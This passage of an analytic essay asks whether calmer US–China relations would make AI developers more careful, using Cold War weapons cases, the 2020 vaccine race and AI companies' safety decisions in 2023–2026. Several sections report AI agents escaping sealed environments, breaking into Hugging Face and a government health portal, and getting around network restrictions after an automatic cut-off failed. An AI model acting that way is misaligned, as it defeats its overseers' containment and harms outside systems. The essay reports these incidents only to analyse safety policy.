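Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, disagreed in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He expected the locks to stop a mentally disturbed person and to deter troops from using the weapons without orders in a crisis, but not yet to defeat a group that seized a weapon. If necessary, headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready as before. Fitting locks to all the weapons assigned to NATO would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose this option, the broadest of Wiesner's five.

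Kennedy signed the order for locks on nuclear weapons in June 1962, less than a year after the Berlin Wall went up and four months before the Cuban missile crisis. One of the most important safety measures of the Cold War therefore came at a very tense time. The locks addressed a danger from America's own forces and allies, and reducing that danger meant giving up little military advantage. The armed forces came to accept the locks partly because they could now spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them, which is a mild case of risk compensation.

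Relations with Moscow later improved, but this did little to speed up the work. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the American defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons had no such locks. Fitting them took another two years. In 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks instead of electronic ones.

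### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. In April 1972, the two superpowers signed a convention banning such weapons, and a month later a summit in Moscow opened the period of reduced tension known as détente. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, which the leadership approved at the end of 1971 and carried out in violation of the treaty. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of which were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. If calm makes developers safer, the programme should have shrunk or at least become more careful.

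Official Soviet records are still largely closed, so historians depend heavily on defectors and former staff. Raymond Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many of them, and Zilinskas gives six reasons for the decision in the National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Several have little to do with hostility. An older programme already existed, with officials who wanted to keep it, and a large civilian industry could serve as cover. The leadership thought it could keep the work secret, which was easier because the treaty had no inspections.

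Soviet scientists had their own motives for promoting biological weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He and his allies argued that the Americans were bound to use genetic engineering for weapons.

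That argument worked because the generals were still afraid. They thought the United States was ahead in the arms race, and they had fought China on the border in 1969. They also doubted that Nixon had really ended the American programme. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces get money.

American agents made the distrust worse by feeding Moscow false reports that the secret work was continuing. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that these reports may have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the reports hadn't affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

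Détente might even have helped the programme. Zilinskas thinks Brezhnev may have welcomed the programme as a way to satisfy colleagues who opposed détente. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told them that the Soviet Union needed Western credit and technology for a while, but would continue its huge military programmes.

A defender of the claim can fairly answer that détente wasn't real calm, since the generals still expected that they might have to fight. But détente was the Cold War's best-known thaw, and if even that wasn't calm enough, diplomacy may rarely produce the calm that the claim requires.

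The reply is also weaker for the years around 1990, when the Cold War was ending. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied that it existed. His military officials routinely lied to him, and he was losing his hold on power. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, promised to abolish the programme but left the same officials in their jobs.

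### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, someone at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and didn't replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that the machines ran for several hours without it, releasing anthrax into the air. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The true number is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

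Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, considered that explanation plausible for years. He changed his mind after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993. His team's study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

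The accident looks like the result of bad maintenance at a plant that no outsider could inspect. Nothing suggests that the staff were hurrying to beat the Americans. Secrecy also allowed the programme to continue after the accident. Production moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where scientists developed a strain three times as lethal. The authorities had reacted similarly in 1937, when they moved a researcher's institute to an island after he carried plague to Moscow.

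American accusations and Soviet denials about the leak also added to the hostility of the 1980s, so in this case it is clearer that carelessness caused tension than the reverse.

### The vaccine race of 2020

On 11 August 2020, Russia became the first country to approve a Covid-19 vaccine for general use. It had tested the vaccine on only 76 people and hadn't begun the trial meant to show whether it worked, which would involve tens of thousands of volunteers. An association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia had asked the health ministry to wait. Russia named the vaccine Sputnik V, after the satellite with which the Soviet Union had beaten the United States into space. American and European companies had already started their large trials, so Russia was behind on testing. It took a risk to be first, much as a laggard does in Stafford and colleagues' model.

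The Western companies had plenty of reasons to follow. The pandemic was killing thousands of people a day, billions of dollars were at stake, and Trump wanted a vaccine before the presidential election in November. But on 8 September, nine competing manufacturers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly promised to seek approval only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. That week, AstraZeneca paused its trials because a volunteer had fallen ill, and its American trial didn't restart for more than six weeks.

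In October, the US Food and Drug Administration asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose before applying. The rule, which the White House had resisted, made approval before the election practically impossible. Pfizer applied on 20 November and received emergency authorisation three weeks later.

The companies still developed their vaccines in record time. They ran stages of testing in parallel, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Much of the speed therefore came from risking money instead of skipping tests.

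Relations between Russia and the West were bad throughout 2020, so the vaccine race can't show what calm would have done, but it does show that developers can keep to a safety standard even when relations are bad. The regulator could refuse to approve a product, and it applied the same rule to every company. The companies also needed the public's trust, because a vaccine is useless if people refuse it, and one firm's dangerous vaccine would have frightened people away from the others. A company could also finish second and still succeed, because there was room for several vaccines.

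Russia was not careful in approving Sputnik V in August 2020, because nobody could have known then that its large trial would report 91.6% effectiveness the following February. The haste may also have lost Russia some of the trust it wanted. Many Russians hesitated to take the vaccine, and Brazil's regulator at first refused imports, saying it lacked adequate data.

### What the cases have in common

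Hostility mattered most in getting dangerous work started. The United States might not have built an atomic bomb during the war if it hadn't feared Germany, and Eisenhower would have had little reason to give up control over nuclear weapons without the fear of a surprise attack. But the work usually continued after the original rival disappeared or relations improved. If AI follows the same pattern, calm will help more before governments create large secret programmes than afterwards.

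Secrecy did more than hostility to keep the Soviet programme dangerous. Secrecy hid the violation from other countries and the accident from its victims. Because nobody admitted the programme existed, better relations couldn't reassure anyone about it.

Institutions mattered too. Countries in the same international climate sometimes made opposite decisions, which tension between them can't explain on its own. Around 1970, the United States closed its biological weapons programme while the Soviet Union enlarged its own. In 2020, Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine before its main trial, while American regulators insisted on more data.

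The vaccine race is probably the closest comparison for an AI company selling a product, since its developers were also private firms with customers and investors. But a vaccine company can't use its product on the public without approval, whereas an AI developer can deploy a new system internally first. A secret government AI project would have more in common with the Soviet laboratories.

### How far four cases can go

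The Soviet case shows that better relations don't always make developers safer, though they may still usually help. Four cases can't show how common the exceptions are. These four are famous because something frightening happened or nearly happened, and a programme that a government quietly dropped when relations improved would be much less likely to appear in a history book.

Each case also has too few changes in tension to separate their effect from other possible causes. When Germany surrendered, the bomb was nearly finished, the war with Japan continued and the rivalry with Stalin was growing. Any of these could explain why nobody slowed down. The surviving evidence can also mislead. The public learned of Eisenhower's instructions only in the 1980s, and historians of AI may wait as long to find out what developers are doing now.

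Unlike nuclear weapons and anthrax, AI helps to design its successors and attracts paying customers, so its developers have reasons to hurry that the bomb-makers and the Soviet biologists lacked. AI researchers also can't calculate the risk of losing control in the way that physicists in 1942 could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This makes it easier for a developer in a hurry to believe that the risk is small.

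## Have AI developers cut safety work under pressure?

AI developers, unlike the vaccine makers of 2020, don't need an American regulator's approval before deployment, so their caution depends largely on rules they wrote themselves. Since 2023 they have shortened some tests, released models without promised safety reports and loosened rules because of competitors. In 2026 two of them stopped or postponed important work to make it safer.

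### Less time for testing

In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its internal approvals. Google was worried about competition from OpenAI, a start-up in the same part of California.

OpenAI later came under similar pressure. According to the Washington Post, staff squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. The launch came one day before Google's annual developers' conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

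In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

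That defence is partly reasonable, because a week of automated testing can cover more than a week of testing by hand. But automation doesn't help with dangers that people find only by using a model for months, and models have become harder to test since GPT-4, so the shorter schedules probably did mean less care.

Missing safety reports are weaker evidence that developers cut safety work. Google had promised to publish safety information about its most capable models, but it published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. It explained that the release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said that the model wasn't advanced enough to need one. Either company may have done safety tests without publishing them, and neither blamed a rival.

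The clearest case of a Chinese rival speeding up an American developer came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bring some releases forward. He also called it invigorating to have a new competitor, a remark that fits commercial competition better than hostility between countries. Nothing he said shows that OpenAI dropped any tests to release sooner.

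### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's main safety rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

As conditions of the clause, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

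The reasoning resembles Polborn's model, in which the least careful player sets the level of danger. If criminals can already use one company's AI system to build a weapon, they gain little from a second company's system. But the argument applies only to dangers that a rival's system has already created. A developer that loses control of its own system adds a new danger, whatever its rival has released.

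If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could lead all the others to lower their safety standards almost to its level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause when it appeared. The same revision made testing for political disinformation voluntary, regardless of what rivals did.

The clause refers only to "another frontier AI developer", so a release in California could trigger it as easily as one in China. Calm between the US and Chinese governments would make the clause less likely to be used only if it made Chinese developers more careful. If OpenAI keeps its promise, any use of the clause will at least be public, whereas a developer can shorten a test without telling anyone.

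### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. Semafor reports that a board member described the change as a move away from the company binding itself in advance, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

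Anthropic (2026) said the new version resulted from more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Otherwise Anthropic could fall behind, which it thinks would itself be bad for safety.

Some of Anthropic's old commitments therefore became recommendations for the whole industry. One was security at level four on RAND's five-level scale, which should stop most attacks by the best state hackers. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

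GovAI points out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard, so the company weakened a promise about the future without immediately doing less safety work. But the promise covered the situation in which a developer would most want to break it, when a model is powerful, its safeguards aren't ready and rivals are close.

The new policy also commits Anthropic to adopting a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. This is the reverse of OpenAI's clause, since a careful rival can lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

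Anthropic's change fits a trust dilemma, in which a developer would hold back if it believed that the others would too. In June 2026 the company offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse.

### OpenAI stops and starts

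OpenAI's largest acts of restraint came after its own systems misbehaved. In July 2026 it suspended internal access to a model built to work on its own for long periods, because the model had failed in new ways. It then replayed some of those situations with stronger monitoring, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI rated everything the monitoring missed as low severity.

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume.

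OpenAI had another reason for caution on 7 August, when it concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 document with the clause about rivals, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. This rule, which OpenAI had written 16 months earlier, gave it a reason to stop well before deployment.

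OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, a step it announced on 18 August. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments before other research, so at least part of the time it lost on capability research went to safety work.

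Fortune (2026) reported that the new procedures gave staff 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alert was a false alarm. If they couldn't tell in that time, they were to halt the activity. A month later, on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic cut-off failed, and that staff did not shut the test down by hand until two and a half hours after the alert.

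In its safety case for that training, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. When this turned out to be false, the company halted training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it restarted training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet and using stored copies of web pages.

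OpenAI had left a few connections open after July, for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set AI agents to attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. So the August pause had ended with serious weaknesses still in place. OpenAI may have returned to work too soon, or the weaknesses may have been hard to find.

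OpenAI attributed both pauses to its own failures and its models' growing abilities, and didn't mention any rival. The pauses show that a company in a close commercial race can stop its most valuable work for a couple of weeks, but not that it would stop for a year, or before anything had gone wrong.

### Amodei's call and Anthropic's delay

On 12 September 2026, between OpenAI's two pauses, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the industry to slow down, even though he had argued in January that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic countries slowed down.

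Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to 12 months. Neither reason involved friendlier relations with China.

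Dario Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, and Anthropic promised to accept them regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) says the companies might need waivers from competition law to make such an agreement.

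In the days before the essay appeared, two researchers publicly explained why they had left Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Joe Benton, who had worked on an Anthropic safety team, described safety researchers who felt trapped because they expected less conscientious people to take their company's place if it stopped.

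On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of voluntary caution than either of OpenAI's pauses.

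The delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. The company had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month to protect the model from theft. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Investors could sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so some delay probably happened.

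Anthropic slowed down compared with its own plans, but it was still moving much faster than in 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company would still make about 77% more progress in a year than it had the year before.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. This delays internal deployment, but safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and a method for making a model more reliable could easily count as both safety and capabilities research.

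### Limits that every company could accept

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on the day Anthropic announced its delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

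They wrote that OpenAI increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had paused without a common rule, and they argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing out.

Altman and Brockman want developers to keep competing, commercially and nationally, while agreeing on standards for superintelligence. If that is possible, developers could become more careful without any change in relations between countries, though Chinese developers would still need a reason to agree to the standards.

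Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, its loss L is the average of −ln p over a long text, and

perplexity = e^L.

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means a better model.

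Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures earlier in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the risk of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. It also quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity was a better measure than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

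Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he also argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is serious because developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code or work as an agent. A company that had reached the limit could put its computing power into reinforcement learning, which would make its model more capable without changing its score. OpenAI had to pause this second stage in August. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore leave out some of the most dangerous training.

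Still, two close rivals had each disclosed commercially sensitive information within a few weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it easier to hold back when they can quickly see each other's internal progress. Occasional self-published figures show rivals much less than that. Nobody had yet agreed to a limit either.

### Which rivals do the companies have in mind?

Technology companies often bring up China when they talk to politicians. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg did this before the Senate in 2018, when he argued against restricting technologies such as facial recognition. *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes a trade group leader who cited China in support of a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

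When developers explain changes to their own safety rules, they refer to "competitors" or "another frontier AI developer" without naming China. These terms include Chinese companies, so China may still have been a factor. But a company that had loosened its rules out of fear of China would have had good reason to say so, since the explanation would have been popular in Washington. The omission is therefore some evidence that fear of China was not the reason.

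Amodei's remarks about the six-week delay suggest that American rivals matter more from week to week than Chinese ones. He said that American developers usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company.

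China matters more to Amodei when he considers stopping AI development altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons against a halt: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Better relations would weaken only the first reason, and perhaps not by much, because he worries about how authoritarian governments would use AI, not just about their relations with Washington.

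So for Anthropic, at least, a calmer world could plausibly allow a longer slowdown, with little effect on a short one. Amodei's proposals for global coordination fit this view, because an agreement with Beijing would let American companies slow down without losing their lead.

### Did care rise and fall with tension?

If fear of China were the main reason for cutting safety work, developers should have become less careful when relations worsened and more careful when they improved. The table lists some of the main decisions alongside the state of relations at the time.

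| Date | What the developer did | Reason it gave | US–China relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promised to pause if safety fell behind | The danger of stronger models | Poor, seven months after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon |
| May 2024 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week | None (staff blamed the launch date) | Somewhat better, after the presidents met in November 2023 |
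| April 2025 | OpenAI added its clause about rivals | Possible careless releases by others | Very poor, with tariffs above 100% on both sides |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Competitors | Better, under a trade truce since October 2025 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announced its pause in reinforcement learning | An incident and a more dangerous model | Better, after Trump's visit to China in May |
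| September 2026 | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | Another incident | Better, with a Chinese state visit and plans for an incident hotline |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed a training run | A higher safety standard | Mixed, with the hotline planned but chip controls still in place |

The decisions of April 2025 and of August and September 2026 fit the claim that calm makes developers safer, and the delay in November 2026 arguably does too. The decisions in the first two rows and the fourth are evidence against it. Anthropic made its strictest promise when relations were bad and withdrew it during a truce.

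Even the cases that fit are weak evidence. OpenAI published its clause on 15 April 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, so its staff had probably written most of it before the trade war reached its peak. The three cases from late 2026 aren't independent, because all followed the same burst of progress and the same alarming summer.

Comparing companies at the same moment is more informative, since they share the same international climate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, two days after the failure that led OpenAI to its second pause. Relations with China were the same for both companies, and the difference was that OpenAI had just had an incident.

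The record is more likely to include pauses than cuts to safety work, because developers announce their pauses, while news of shortened tests usually comes from unhappy employees. A company could have cut a lot of safety work during a tense month without anyone outside learning of it. The table also omits Chinese developers, although rising tension might affect them more because it threatens their supply of chips.

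### Other reasons to be careful

The most important alternative explanation for the pauses is probably that models can do more. The model that OpenAI tested for a week in 2024 couldn't have broken into another company by itself. A developer with the same attitude to risk in 2024 and 2026 would have been far more cautious in 2026 because the risks were greater. The pauses therefore look like a bigger change in attitude than they were.

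Some safety work also became harder to avoid. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to show how its practices matched a California law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. Since August 2025 it had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of users, and such cases give a company's lawyers reason to want careful testing and good records.

Domestic politics changed as well. OpenAI signed the White House accord while its most capable models were still paused. Companies that expect new rules may want to look responsible, or to influence the rules by adopting their own version early. Either motive would make them more careful regardless of relations between the United States and China.

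People usually blame commercial rivalry when developers cut safety work, and both Amodei and his critic Karpf think it makes the risks worse. But it can also reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. Some of that rise came from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a great loss.

Amodei relies on this effect in what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But a developer that copies a rival's safety practices can also copy its speed. Mowshowitz likes Amodei's tactic but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which encourages others to race as well.

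## Do rivals act on safety when relations are calm or when they are alarmed?

OpenAI paused its training in 2026 because something had gone wrong, not because international relations had improved. Governments may behave the same way. If rivals agree on safety only after a scare, calm could do harm by making the problem seem less urgent. People who take this view often cite the Cuban missile crisis, because the United States and the Soviet Union made two important nuclear agreements within a year of it.

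### From Cuba to the hotline

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks nuclear war seemed possible. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The two leaders had struggled to communicate. Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Khrushchev had his final decision read out on Moscow radio because diplomatic channels were too slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

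A scare can lead enemies to agree because they learn something about the danger and about each other. On the worst day of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Both leaders could see that a war might start without either of them choosing it. Each had also watched the other back away from war, and enemies can believe each other's promises more easily when they share the same fear.

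In the race models, enmity falls when a disaster looks worse. Suppose a government counts its rival's success as a loss of 30 and a disaster as a loss of 100. Its enmity is then 30/100, or 0.3. If a scare makes it count a disaster as a loss of 200, its enmity falls to 0.15, even though it likes its rival no better. In the example from Stafford and colleagues' model, an enmity of 0.15 was low enough for both sides to wait. But a scare can also make the rival's success look worse. If the loss from the rival's success rises to 90 at the same time, enmity rises to 0.45.

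The Cuban missile crisis is only partial evidence that alarm leads rivals to act on safety. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and by the time of the crisis people had already suggested a hotline and the public had worried for years about fallout from nuclear tests. Relations had also improved by the summer of 1963. In June Kennedy gave a speech asking Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and Soviet newspapers printed it. The crisis may have started the process that calmer relations then allowed the two governments to finish.

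The agreements also did little to slow the arms race. The hotline did not limit any weapons, and both countries carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, mostly underground. After backing down in public, the Soviet leadership spent the following years building far more long-range missiles.

### Geneva, where only one side was worried

In November 2023, as relations were recovering from a very bad year, President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and discussed the dangers of AI. Just before the meeting, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) quoted a journalist's prediction that Beijing wanted to use AI talks "to complain about tech controls".

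A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they found the risk of losing control of AI rather abstract, since it had little to do with how China was using the technology.

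The Geneva talks suggest that better relations are not enough to make rivals act on safety. The two governments were getting on better than a year earlier, and their officials met in person, but there was no danger that both governments feared.

Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. No recent AI scare had prompted the agreement, so it counts against the view that rivals act only when they are alarmed. But the promise was easy to make, because neither government was known to want a machine deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. It also placed no obligations on the companies that build AI.

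Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he found it "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. Relations worsened sharply during the 2025 trade war and improved under that October's truce, but the AI talks didn't resume until about half a year later. This delay suggests that calm alone isn't enough to produce safety measures.

### What Mythos changed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. American officials saw it as a cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and hospitals. The Los Angeles Times reported that before Trump visited Beijing in May, alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving the talks and setting up an emergency channel.

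The administration had ignored the subject for more than a year, then took it up within weeks of the scare. The officials involved gave the scare as their reason, which is stronger evidence that alarm prompted the change than the timing alone. But Trump's visit was already going ahead, and it gave the officials an occasion to talk.

Alarm led to little action. After the May summit, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI. By mid-September, the countries had made little progress, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

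The model also gave each country a new reason to fear the other. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Someone who despairs of catching up might welcome an agreement to slow down, or might demand more chips. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in an article on threats from AI, warning that people could use them to attack China's critical infrastructure. A treaty on loss of control wouldn't address that worry, because he was concerned about American AI doing what Americans wanted.

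### The September summit

By September both governments had more to worry about. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and one had got into an Australian government health portal. Chinese officials were concerned about weaknesses that an American security firm had used AI to find in WeChat, China's main messaging and payment app.

That month, as part of a round of trade talks, the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. A few days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington. The governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces (CBS News,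 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The incident channel suits the kind of event that had frightened people. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. The Cold War hotline served a similar purpose in June 1967, when Washington used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft near the fighting between Israel and Egypt were going to help a damaged American ship.

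The governments had announced the channel without saying what counts as an incident or who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, he said, and probably hire technical staff. On 10 November Bessent gave a speech about the plans without saying whether the channel was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

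The rules for companies are the part most likely to affect how developers behave. A company that has to tell its government whenever its agents escape has a stronger reason to prevent escapes. But this effect would be indirect and would depend on penalties that neither country had announced for this purpose.

Trump told reporters that even with the agreement, the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was so far ahead.

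### Shenzhen and the November talks

In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Three days after that, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

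The meeting was unusually warm. Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, and Trump told him they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge. Xi called for coordination against the risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Neither government explained which operations the agreement covered or how anyone would check compliance.

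Trump went further at the White House on 20 November, after his return. He said that AI, which he prefers to call SI, for "super intelligence", "may be too super", and added, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

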